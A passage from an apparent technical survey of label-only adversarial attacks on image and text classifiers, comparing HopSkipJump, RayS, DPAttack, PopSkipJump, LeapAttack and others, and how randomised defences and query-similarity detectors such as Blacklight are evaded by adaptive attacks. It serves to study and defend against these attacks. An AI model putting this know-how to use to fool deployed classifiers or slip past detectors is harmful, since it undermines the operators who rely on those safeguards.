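| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 45.86 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 23.15 | 34.28 | 13.06 | 18.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
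| Prior-OPT | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 12.73 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

In each of these columns, ARS-OPT-S or PARS-OPT has the lowest distortion of the attacks tested, which supports the claim to have beaten all 13. But momentum accounts for only part of this advantage. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, plain ARS-OPT ended slightly behind Sign-OPT. Its clearest success was in targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, where it needed about 6,000 queries to match Sign-OPT's distortion after 20,000. Even there, some of the gain may come from its fixed step size, because Sign-OPT uses queries to search for a good one.

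Sampling from the subspace had a more consistent effect, reducing ARS-OPT's distortion by 42% to 58% in every column. Surrogates helped most at the start of untargeted attacks and made almost no difference to the final targeted results. Combining the two can increase distortion. In the untargeted attack on Inception-v4, adding the subspace to PARS-OPT with two surrogates raised the distortion after 2,000 queries from 9.91 to 20.52.

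### Searching without a gradient estimate

Maho and colleagues noticed that HopSkipJump's distortion stays constant while the attack uses queries to estimate the gradient, and that the number of queries per estimate made little difference to its speed. Their 2020 attack, SurFree, uses no queries for gradient estimates.

Let r be the distance from x* to the current boundary point and u the direction to it. SurFree picks a random direction v perpendicular to u and searches along the points

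x* + r cos ω (cos ω · u + sin ω · v).

These points form a circle whose diameter is the line from x* to the boundary point. If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, the closest boundary point in the plane lies on the circle. In that case, if the point at angle ω is adversarial, so are the points at all smaller angles on the same side. SurFree can therefore try a few angles on both sides, starting with the largest, and then find the best angle by binary search.

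In the running example, with the boundary x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 and a starting point of (5, 0), the circle has centre (2.5, 0) and radius 2.5. The search ends at (1, 2), the nearest boundary point.

In two dimensions there is only one plane to search, but on a photograph a random plane captures very little of the gradient. Suppose an attack on the flat boundary in the earlier ImageNet example starts at distance 50, and the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. Searching 12 random planes reduces the distance only to about 46. If each plane takes ten queries, that search uses 120 queries, and HopSkipJump reaches 35 with about the same number.

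SurFree does better in practice because it draws v mostly from low frequencies. With directions from a subspace of 9,408 dimensions that contains half the squared gradient, 12 planes would reduce the distance to about 31, while one iteration of QEBA in the same subspace would reduce it to about 18. Measurements by Xu and colleagues are consistent with these estimates. In untargeted attacks, SurFree was ahead of HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but behind it after 10,000, and it trailed QEBA at both points.

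*RayS*, also from 2020, is a search designed for the ℓ∞ norm. If the margin S is nearly linear, the best change under an ℓ∞ limit moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. RayS therefore considers only directions whose entries are +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere, then flips the signs across the whole image, each half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip if it brings the boundary closer. One query at the current best distance is enough to reject an unhelpful flip. Sign-OPT uses the same test, but RayS acts on each answer separately instead of averaging them.

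Flipping whole blocks works if neighbouring pixels tend to have the same gradient sign, and the attack can succeed even when many of the signs are wrong. *Prior Convictions* (2018) reported that estimating 20% of the signs correctly was enough to make the classifier mislabel more than 60% of images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Random guessing gets half the signs right, so this presumably means that the attacker knows 20% of them and sets the rest at random.

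The query savings are large under the ℓ∞ norm. Yuan and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network with a perturbation limit of 0.03 and a limit of 1,000 queries. RayS succeeded on 67.6% of images, HopSkipJump on 12.6% and Sign-OPT on 4.9%.

### Better starting directions

RayS starts from the same direction for every image. DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, also searches for gradient signs but uses the image to choose its starting direction, which takes no queries. It divides the image into small blocks, applies the discrete cosine transform to each, and measures how much each frequency varies between blocks. It then adds random noise with the same variation to each frequency, converts the result back to pixels, and uses the sign of each pixel's change as the starting direction. On a ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along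 these directions and 0.533 along RayS's starting direction.

Liu and colleagues say this is because classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. On a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across brightness and the two colour channels. On the ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel to which the classifiers were most sensitive. The starting directions still worked well on that network, so the correlation cannot fully explain their success.

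DPAttack also searches differently from RayS, which cuts the image into equal blocks. DPAttack groups neighbouring pixels that have the same sign in the starting direction and flips each group together. With blocks 8 pixels wide, an ImageNet photograph has about 11,000 such groups, compared with 150,528 separate values.

The following success rates are for untargeted attacks on the ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. ADBA is a version of RayS that compares two flips at a time without measuring their exact boundary distances.

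| Queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A separate test on a vision transformer, with 500 queries, varied both the starting direction and the search method. ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images whether it started from RayS's direction or the frequency-based one. DPAttack's grouping raised success to 85.5% with the frequency-based start but left it at 75.5% with RayS's, which has the same sign everywhere and so has no pattern to group by. By 500 queries, the frequency-based start therefore helped mainly by giving the search a pattern to use.

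The hard part of a targeted attack is finding any direction that reaches the target class. GuidedRay (September 2026) starts with one or more images of that class. It alters one by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and uses the signs of the altered image's differences from x* as a direction. It then queries one point along this direction, at the same ℓ2 distance from x* as the altered image. If the classifier gives that point the target label, GuidedRay measures the distance to the boundary and continues with RayS's search. Otherwise it tries another variation.

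With one target image and 1,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, compared with 14.1% for RayS and 8.7% for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, at a looser limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 24.6%, RayS on 0% and HopSkipJump on 18.3%. Some of GuidedRay's advantage over RayS comes from the target image, which RayS does not use. When Yuan and colleagues gave RayS a single starting direction derived from such an image, it improved only modestly on CIFAR-100, so trying many variations matters more than having the target image.

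GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries on ImageNet rose from 40.2% with one target image to 77.4% with 30. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where almost any direction leads to a misclassification, it performed about the same as RayS.

Part of the explanation for GuidedRay is doubtful. Yuan and colleagues report that the one-query check accepted 47% of directions derived from target images on ImageNet, but only 10% of such rays reached the target class in their full scans. Checking a single point on a ray cannot succeed more often than scanning the whole ray, so the two tests must have used different settings. The complete attack's success rates do not depend on either figure.

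### Better estimates or extra knowledge

Momentum is the only one of these changes that improves the attack without adding information about images or other models, and its benefit ranged from nothing to a saving of about two-thirds of the queries. Savings are more reliable when the attack uses such information. With the same number of labels, QEBA's gradient estimate has nearly three times the cosine similarity to the true gradient that HopSkipJump's has, because QEBA samples from a subspace that excludes most of the directions in which the gradient is weak. RayS and DPAttack rely on similar regularities in images. An attacker can use this information without making extra queries, as long as the attacked model's gradients follow the usual pattern.

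Surrogates and target images are additional resources that an attacker may not have. Yuan and colleagues left surrogate-based attacks out of their comparison for this reason. With two surrogates, PARS-OPT had a distortion of 9.91 on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, a level that Sign-OPT reached only after 8,000 to 10,000. This difference reflects the value of the surrogates as much as the quality of the algorithm.

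Better starting points save queries mainly at the beginning. DPAttack's lead over RayS was 38.5 percentage points after 50 queries, 8 points after 1,000, and zero after 5,000. The advantage lasts longer in targeted attacks, because an attack must find an input classified as the target class before it can refine it. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, RayS had no successes even after 5,000 queries.

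## Random labels and defended models

HopSkipJump estimates gradients without a surrogate, scores, or a model that has gradients, but it depends on four conditions, any of which a defender can try to remove. The model has to give the same input the same label every time, and it has to return labels even for inputs close to the decision boundary. The boundary has to lie near x*, or no small change can succeed. The model also has to accept thousands of nearly identical queries.

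### One wrong answer in a binary search

Suppose the label test is wrong 5% of the time, and that blends of x* and x̃ become adversarial at α = 0.6. Binary search first queries α = 0.5. If the answer is wrongly +1, the search continues between 0 and 0.5, where there is no boundary. Every correct answer from then on is −1, so the search converges to 0.5 and returns a point that still has the original label.

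If x̃ is 10 units from x*, this point is 1 unit short of the boundary along the line. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, HopSkipJump's probes would be only 10/784, or about 0.013, long. Unless the line runs almost parallel to the boundary, no probe can cross the boundary, and the labels in the batch differ only because of errors. An MNIST search takes 15 queries, and the chance that all 15 answers are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Errors late in the search do less harm because the remaining interval is already short.

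Each wrong label reverses one direction in the average. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, while the noise perpendicular to the gradient stays the same. The attacker then needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes to reach the same cosine similarity to the true gradient. An attack that takes 100 probes with correct labels takes 123 at an error rate of 5%, 156 at 10% and 400 at 25%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

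Making each query three times and taking the majority label reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.7% and raises the chance of an error-free search on MNIST from 46% to 90%. For probes, however, voting is an inefficient use of queries. With 300 queries, 100 voted probes are equivalent to about 97 error-free ones, while 300 different probes with one query each are equivalent to 243.

### How PopSkipJump copes with noise

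PopSkipJump, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the binary search with one that can recover from errors. The attack assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between x̃ and x*. It keeps a probability distribution over three unknowns: the position of the boundary, the steepness of the curve and a background error rate. It queries the point where the answer should be most informative, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

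If the boundary is equally likely to lie in either half of the line, and the attacker knows that the error rate is 5%, a wrong answer at the midpoint makes the wrong half 19 times as likely as the correct half. The correct half is still possible, and a correct answer at the midpoint makes the two halves equally likely again. A second correct answer there makes the correct half 19 times as likely as the wrong one.

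The attack then uses its estimate of the noise to choose the number of probes, B. For a sharp boundary and a point exactly on it, it multiplies HopSkipJump's number by the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² given above. In general, it calculates the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach on a model without noise, and solves for the B that gives the same cosine with noise. It recalculates B every ten queries and stops searching once B has changed by no more than ten, because more searching would then use about as many queries as it saves.

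PopSkipJump also drops HopSkipJump's test of whether each step ends at an adversarial point, since a reliable test would take many queries. Instead, it extends the next search to 1.5 times the distance from x*, so the search line is more likely to cross the boundary.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested these changes on 500 MNIST images, replacing a share of the labels with different ones chosen at random. The table gives the median distance from x* to the boundary along the direction that each attack found, with the median number of queries in brackets. Only the ratios between distances are meaningful, because the paper also prints these results on a scale 100 times smaller.

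| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) |
| 5% | 0.63 (17,856) | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) |
| 10% | 0.65 (17,931) | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) |

PopSkipJump kept its accuracy by using about 25% more queries. The Boundary Attack did worst, with its distance rising from 0.46 to 15.58 when 5% of labels were wrong, and voting made no difference. The noise was also milder than it appears from the percentages, because MNIST has ten classes, and when a random label replaces an adversarial one, the input still counts as adversarial eight times out of nine.

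### Randomness as a defence

Some defences deliberately make a classifier random by adding noise to the input, switching off random parts of the network, or randomly cropping and resizing the image. Far from the decision boundary, repeated queries on the same image almost always return the same label. At the boundary, the two labels are about equally likely, and the probabilities change gradually in between.

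Very short probes work poorly here because they all land where the two labels are almost equally likely. As long as the label probability changes linearly, doubling the probe length doubles the useful signal and cuts the number of probes needed to a quarter. PopSkipJump therefore uses probes of length √d·‖x̃ − x*‖/100. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.55 times the distance to x*, or about 1,700 times HopSkipJump's probe length. The boundary's curvature limits how much longer the probes can be.

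With these changes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under several kinds of randomness. For each kind, they reached nearly the same distortion as HopSkipJump did on the same networks without randomness. They concluded that the randomised defences add almost no robustness. That is right for an attacker with unlimited queries. But randomness can still protect a model under a strict query limit, because at high noise levels PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million queries, orders of magnitude more than on a fixed model.

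Random labels also give ordinary users inconsistent answers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which concerns attacks that use scores, gives this as a reason to prefer a fixed rule, along with the risk that an attacker repeats a query until both possible outputs appear. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a classifier, fixes its random changes for each input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new, but the same inputs always get wrong answers. Such a scheme would stop an attacker from correcting a binary search by voting over repeated queries. But if the errors at neighbouring inputs are independent, they would still partly cancel in an average over different probes.

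### Hiding the gradient or moving the boundary

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on three defended MNIST models in 2019. The first used defensive distillation, which makes gradients vanish. The second was a region-based classifier, which labels many random points around the input and returns the most common label. The third had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples that its trainers generate as training proceeds. Success means a wrong label within an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.3:

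| Defended model | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1,000 | 86% |
| | 50,000 | 99% |
| Region-based classifier | 2,000 | 82% |
| Adversarial training | 50,000 | 11.0% |

The earlier one-number example shows why the first and last models differ. With S(x) = x² − 0.36, the label changes at 0.6. Suppose the defender replaces S with tanh(1000·S), which is almost exactly −1 or +1 everywhere except near 0.6. A white-box attacker at x = 0.3 now finds no usable slope, but every label is the same as before, so a hard-label attack runs as it did. If training instead moves the boundary from 0.6 to 0.9, an attacker starting at x = 0.3 has to change x by at least 0.6 instead of 0.3, however good its gradient estimates are.

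BIM, a white-box attack that follows the true gradient in small steps, also had a low success rate on the adversarially trained model. It succeeded on only 7.4% of images, so the low rate was not a weakness specific to label-only attacks. When Liu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks in January 2026, ADBA gained only 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet over the hierarchical search that RayS uses, and lost 0.5 on CIFAR-10. DPAttack gained more than 6 points on ImageNet.

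The region-based classifier caused HopSkipJump some difficulty because the random points it samples make labels near the boundary unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore had to stop the binary search much earlier, at a threshold of 0.01. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, the attack then matched a white-box attack designed for such defences.

### Refusing to label uncertain inputs

Chen and colleagues suggested that restricting queries near the boundary or adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs might work better, but they did not test either defence.

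In the one-number example, suppose the classifier returns "unknown" whenever S is within 0.1 of zero, that is, for x between 0.51 and 0.68. An attacker at 0.3 who needs a definite wrong label must now move by 0.38 instead of 0.3. The label test still changes sign at the outer edge of the "unknown" region, so this kind of refusal acts like a modest shift of the boundary. However, inputs between 0.51 and 0.6, which were classified correctly, no longer get a label. If the attacker only wants to avoid the correct label, "unknown" counts as success and the necessary change falls to 0.21.

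A defence can also look better than it is when the classifier often abstains instead of returning a label. *Robust Privacy* (2026) studies smoothed classifiers, which vote over noisy copies of an input and can abstain when the vote is too close. The paper required the classifier to always return a label when testing attacks that reconstruct private data or copy a model. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the classifier abstained, which happens often on hard tasks. An attack's success rate against an abstaining classifier therefore means little unless the classifier's abstention rate on ordinary inputs is also reported.

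Boundary Detection, a 2022 method closer to the other suggestion, flags accounts that send many inputs whose two highest scores are almost equal. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, object that such queries may appear only when the attacker is close to success. This objection is weaker for HopSkipJump, which reaches the boundary in its first binary search, usually while the image still looks very different from x*.

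### Detecting runs of similar queries

Almost all of HopSkipJump's queries are probes, which are nearly identical to one another. If the current distance to x* is 1, two probes on a CIFAR-10 image are typically less than 0.0005 apart. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing past queries and looking for runs of similar ones. *Blacklight* (2020) reduced the computation this comparison needs by converting each query to a small set of hash values, short codes that similar images tend to share. It flags a query that shares too many hash values with an earlier one.

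Blacklight works well against an unmodified HopSkipJump. On CIFAR-10, it detected 98% of the attack's queries in *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025), 95% in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and 100% in the tests of Lee and colleagues, who used only the first 50 queries of each attack. The same three papers report 24%, 21% and 100% for the Boundary Attack, so detection rates for other attacks depend heavily on the experimental settings. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues found that Blacklight had a detection rate of 95% against one of the competing attacks they tested and 100% against the rest, but it failed against a modified version of DPAttack.

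There are two main objections to similarity detection. First, ordinary users also send similar images, such as frames from a camera. When Lee and colleagues ran Blacklight on 100 sequences of camera stills for each of two models, it flagged all 100 for one model and 96 for the other. Retuning removed these false alarms but cut the share of attack sequences it caught from 100% to 53% and 41%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that such detectors cannot avoid this trade-off. Second, an attacker can adapt to the detector. A 2023 method for doing this defeats Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector, in most cases.

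Newer detectors examine the whole sequence of queries. Park and colleagues measure the angle between successive changes in the query image. Gradient estimation adds independent random directions to an image. If three of these, u₁, u₂ and u₃, have length 1, they are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the cosine between u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂ is about −1/2. Queries in a binary search lie on one line, so the cosine is +1 or −1. Ordinary images give widely scattered values. The detector trained on these patterns caught at least 99.9% of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT queries.

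Li and colleagues connect each query to the most similar earlier one. An attack builds a dense tree, while ordinary queries form scattered groups. Their detector needed about 18 to 21 queries to catch HopSkipJump, fewer than its first batch of probes. The next table compares both new detectors with the older ones. The adaptive results cover HopSkipJump in the first paper and an average over six attacks in the second:

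| Test | Blacklight | PIHA | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: similar film frames flagged | 25% | 26% | 18% |
| Park and colleagues: adaptive attack succeeds | 75% | 71% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues: video frames flagged | 32% | 24% | 0.2% |
| Li and colleagues: adaptive attacks succeed | 78% | 88% | 4% |

Lee and colleagues (June 2026) built a detector that uses the model's scores, which the defender can see even when the attacker cannot. When the detector finds a run of similar images, it tests whether their scores are correlated over time. An attack chooses its queries based on earlier answers, so its scores tend to drift, while those of camera stills should not. The detector caught all 100 attack sequences on each model and flagged none of the camera stills. The adaptive version of HopSkipJump never succeeded against the detector's similarity stage, but the test used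 only 20 images per dataset, so the true success rate on each could be as high as about 14%.

The adaptive results are weaker evidence than they look, because the 2023 method targets detectors that compare pairs of queries, and Blacklight also seemed reliable until researchers designed an attack against it. Park and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their own detector and found that it depends on attack queries arriving close together. With ten unrelated queries for every attack query, it missed nearly all of HopSkipJump's queries. Filtering out unrelated images first raised detection back above 99%.

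Li and colleagues' detector also wrongly flagged an average of 0.04% of ordinary queries. At that rate, a service that handles a million ordinary queries a day would have about 400 false alarms daily.

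## Why the estimates fail on discrete inputs

The attacks described so far add real numbers to an input, and those numbers can be as small as the attacker needs. A text attacker can't do this, because no word lies a thousandth of the way from "good" to "fine". Hard-label attacks fail when the inputs are discrete in this way, but they still work well when only the model is discontinuous, so that its scores jump while the input changes smoothly.

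### Discontinuous models

A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.4. Its scores stay constant until a pixel crosses a threshold, and then they jump. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, so white-box attacks that follow it fail, but attacks that use only labels can still work.

Suppose a decision tree changes its label when x₁ passes 0.6. The boundary is then flat and perpendicular to the x₁ axis. HopSkipJump's probes on the two sides average to a vector roughly perpendicular to the boundary, and OPT's boundary distance g(θ) changes smoothly as the ray turns. Chen and colleagues remark that "gradient direction" needs a different definition for models without gradients. The direction perpendicular to the boundary can serve as that definition, except at corners where two flat sections meet.

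Cheng and colleagues tested OPT on gradient-boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees. On MNIST, where the trees were 98.09% accurate, the mean ℓ2 distortion was 0.61 after an average of 5,125 queries and 0.55 after 32,230. Their convolutional network for MNIST was harder to attack, with a distortion of 1.19 after 22,940 queries. On HIGGS, a two-class dataset from particle physics, the distortion for the trees fell from 0.35 after 4,229 queries to 0.17 after 29,598.

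However, g jumps for some trees, as it did at the edge of the disc. Suppose a point is adversarial when x₁ > 1 and x₂ < 0.5. The ray from x* = (0, 0) along (1, 0.49) enters this region at a distance of 1.11, but the ray along (1, 0.51) never enters it.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a harder case, a model that first binarises an MNIST image by setting every pixel above a threshold to 1 and every other pixel to 0. A random forest, in which many trees vote, then classifies the result. With a threshold of 0.5, the median ℓ2 distortion fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, and after 25,000 queries 99% of the attacks had a distortion of 3 or less. The Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries. Over 91% of MNIST pixels are above 0.9 or below 0.1, so flipping one of them takes a change of at least 0.4. A distortion of 3 can therefore flip at most 56 of these pixels in a 784-pixel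 image.

With a threshold of 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. This is a weak test, because an attacker can raise all 784 pixels by slightly more than 0.1, which makes every image binarise to the same solid white square with a distortion of only about 2.8. For most digits, an adversarial example within a distance of 3 therefore exists whatever the forest has learned.

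The forest receives only zeros and ones, but the attacker submits grey values. Binary search can bring a pixel so close to 0.5 that even a tiny probe changes the bit that reaches the forest. An attacker who had to submit pure black or white pixels could not do this.

### Images with 256 grey levels

Ordinary image files are an intermediate case. They usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring grey levels are 1/255, or about 3.9 × 10⁻³, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Attack papers often leave this spacing out of their problem definition. As recently as January 2026, Liu and colleagues defined the attacked model as a function of d real numbers.

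At a distance of 10 from x*, HopSkipJump's prescribed probe for an ImageNet photograph has length 10/150,528, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. It changes a typical pixel value by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, and one grey level is about 23,000 times as large. If the image already consists of whole grey levels, every probe rounds back to the same image, because even a probe that put its entire length into one pixel value would move it by less than half a level. All the labels in the batch are then equal, so the estimate is exactly zero once HopSkipJump subtracts their mean.

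The attack does slightly better if the attacker can submit unrounded values and the service rounds them. If those values are spread evenly between grey levels, a probe moves about five of the 150,528 across a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by a whole level. The label then depends on which values happen to be near a threshold.

Longer probes solve this problem early in an attack. A probe that moves each value by about one grey level has a length of 1.5, and in the PopSkipJump experiments, HopSkipJump tolerated probes several orders of magnitude longer than prescribed. But after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distortion on ImageNet was 0.84, so at that stage the probe would be longer than the distance to x*. A distortion of 0.84 is itself close to the limit of the format. Storing it in an image file with changes of one level each would mean altering only about 30% of the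 values.

Rounding can also undo a finished adversarial example, because the attack leaves it almost exactly on the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), optimizes over real-valued pixels and then rounds them. If the rounded image is no longer good enough, a greedy search repairs it by changing one pixel value at a time. The paper describes the damage from rounding as slight, but not negligible when the changes to the image are very small.

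In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) later measured much more damage from rounding. They examined 35 methods and found that 29 did not account for it. They then ran 20 published tools with default settings, and 14 lost some of their successes. On 100 ImageNet images, rounding cut the success rate of the Boundary Attack from 100% to 28% and that of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 100% to 10%. BIM, which moves in whole grey levels, lost nothing. The tools attacked different networks, so small differences between them mean little. These results probably differ from the 2016 paper's because that paper's observation came from MNIST, where distortions are larger, and because its success rates already include the repair.

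Bu and colleagues warn that a binary search towards the boundary makes an attack's step sizes uncontrollable. HopSkipJump runs such a search in every iteration, though they did not test HopSkipJump itself.

*DMS* (2024) proposes rounding more carefully, moving each value up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A label-only attacker can estimate those signs only poorly. With 100 probes on an ImageNet photograph, nearly half would be wrong.

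Rounding is one of several processing steps that can weaken these attacks. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single step in front of a classifier can make query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. Many different inputs become the same image after such a step, so the attacker wastes queries on differences that never reach the classifier. The researchers also consider cropping, resizing and JPEG compression, so the factor of seven does not measure rounding alone. They add that an attacker who knows about the step can do much better.

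### Text as points in space

Each pixel value has 256 possible levels, so an attacker can treat an image as continuous for most of the attack and deal with rounding at the end. Words cannot be approximated this way. A text attack usually gives each word a synonym set, the finite list of words allowed to replace it. The attack can compare words geometrically by using a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector so that words used in similar ways lie near each other. A text is then a point in a high-dimensional space, and the difference between two texts is a vector.

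However, an attacker can query only points that correspond to actual texts, so the label test φ is undefined everywhere else. A ray from x* in a random direction almost never passes through another text, so it has no boundary distance g(θ). No text lies on the decision boundary. Graphs have the same problem because an edge between two nodes is either present or absent.

*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on text classifiers and gives three reasons why HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT cannot be transferred directly to text. Binary search needs a continuous path, but texts occupy only scattered points in the embedding space. The image attacks also assume that they can sample directions without restriction. Finally, adding an estimated gradient to the input may produce a point that matches no available word. Beyond these three problems, image attacks assume that probes can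 be arbitrarily small and that distance tracks visible change, and both assumptions fail for text.

### Missing midpoints and large steps

*LeapAttack* gives the example of a film review that reads "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids". Replacing "wonderful" with "ravishing" changes the classifier's label from positive to negative. A binary search between the two versions would start at the midpoint of the two words' embeddings, but no word has that embedding, so the search cannot make its first query.

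If an attack has replaced four words, 14 texts lie between the original and the altered text, each with some but not all of the four original words restored. These texts do not form a single path, because the attacker can restore the words in 24 different orders. The label may change at a different point in each order, and it may change several times within one order.

An attacker also cannot make small probes in text. HopSkipJump relies on short probes to limit the effect of curvature, but a probe in text cannot be shorter than the distance to the nearest permitted word. In "The prime rib was delicious", the smallest possible change to "delicious" is to replace the whole word, and Ye and colleagues flipped the label by using "loverly" instead.

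Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, point out that the embeddings of synonyms may not be close together. Their white-box experiments suggest how much this matters. On Yelp reviews, with up to 20% of the words replaced, an attack that chose replacements from the true gradient succeeded on 9.1% of texts. An attack that tried replacements one at a time, and kept whichever raised the target score most, succeeded on 45.0%. Their own method, which uses the gradient to choose positions and then tests real words there, succeeded on 55.9%. The gradient helped to locate important words but was a poor guide to their replacements. A label-only attack would face the same problem even if it estimated the gradient perfectly.

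### Uneven directions and steps between words

HopSkipJump samples its directions evenly, so that movements to one side cancel movements to the other. Lei and colleagues give a text example, "like to eat lunch in this cafe", in which "like" can be replaced with "fancy", "love" or "adore", and "to" has no replacements. All three replacements are at least as enthusiastic as "like", so the attacker cannot probe in the less enthusiastic direction.

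If the directions are uneven and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a covariance matrix C that describes their spread along each axis, the average of φu at a flat boundary points along C∇S instead of ∇S. In the earlier example in the plane, ∇S = (1, 2). If the available directions spread five times as widely along x₁ as along x₂, the average points along (25, 2), and its cosine with the true gradient is only 0.52. A step in this direction still leads to the adversarial side, but it moves mostly parallel to the boundary. Using more probes does not correct this, because the error is in the average itself.

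Even an accurate gradient estimate may not produce a useful word change. For example, in the headline "Brockton upset makes Waltham's day", the word "day" might have the embedding (0, 0) and its only replacement (1, 0.3), while the estimated gradient points along (0, 1). After a step of length 0.4, the nearest word is still "day", so the text doesn't change. After a step of length 2, the replacement is slightly nearer, at a distance of 1.97 compared with 2 for "day", but choosing it moves the embedding 1 unit sideways and only 0.3 in the intended direction.

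Ye and colleagues attacked this news item by replacing "day" with "jours", French for "days", which changed the label from sports to world news. The replacement came from the synonym set, so the query was valid, but the headline no longer makes sense in English.

### Distance and visible change

An image can change by one grey level at every pixel without anyone noticing, but a reader can see every replaced word. A text attack therefore has to preserve meaning, which simple distances measure badly. In "The service was great", replacing "great" with either "good" or "awful" gives a perturbation rate (the share of words changed) of 25%. But "awful" makes a negative label correct, so that version is not an adversarial example.

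Embedding distance does not fully solve this, because opposites such as "great" and "awful" appear in similar sentences and can lie close together. LeapAttack uses embeddings adjusted to separate such pairs. It also measures semantic similarity, using a separate sentence-encoding model to score how close two texts are in meaning. That score comes from another neural network, so neither a low nor a high value guarantees what a reader would notice.

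Human readers are a better check of whether an altered text keeps its original label. Lei and colleagues asked five people to label 60 texts, half of which had been altered by paraphrasing sentences and words. The majority label was correct for every altered Yelp review. The test was small, but it indicates that an attack can change a review's wording while preserving its sentiment.

### Two words that must change together

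Even if an attacker had a perfect synonym set, single replacements might reveal nothing. Consider a sentiment classifier that adds up a weight for each word and returns "positive" if the total exceeds 1.5. In "The food was great and the staff were friendly", let "great" and "friendly" have weight 2 each, and let their replacements "fine" and "polite" have weight 0.5 each. All other words have weight zero, and the margin S is 1.5 minus the total:

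| Food | Staff | S | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | friendly | −2.5 | −1 |
| fine | friendly | −1.0 | −1 |
| great | polite | −1.0 | −1 |
| fine | polite | 0.5 | +1 |

Either replacement raises S by 1.5, so an attacker who can read S learns that it helps. An attacker who can read only φ gets −1 both times, the same as for the original text.

This classifier would be easy to attack if its inputs were continuous. If both weights could fall gradually from 2 to 0.5, a binary search would stop close to the point where each is 0.75. A slight decrease in either weight there would make the input adversarial and a slight increase would make it non-adversarial, so each word would be informative on its own, but the text has no such point.

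The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of options. Suppose a text has 20 words with 50 options each, counting the original word, and the label changes only if two particular words receive two particular replacements. All 980 single replacements return −1. There are 456,190 ways to replace exactly two words, so finding the right one by trying them in random order takes about 228,000 queries on average.

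Changing every word at once works better if the other replacements do not interfere. When the attacker picks one of the 50 options at random for every word, one text in 2,500 contains the right pair of replacements. The attacker can then restore the original words one at a time, keeping each one that leaves the label adversarial, which takes 20 more queries. LeapAttack and other label-only text attacks also start from random replacements because they get no signal near the original text.

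### Counting the possible texts

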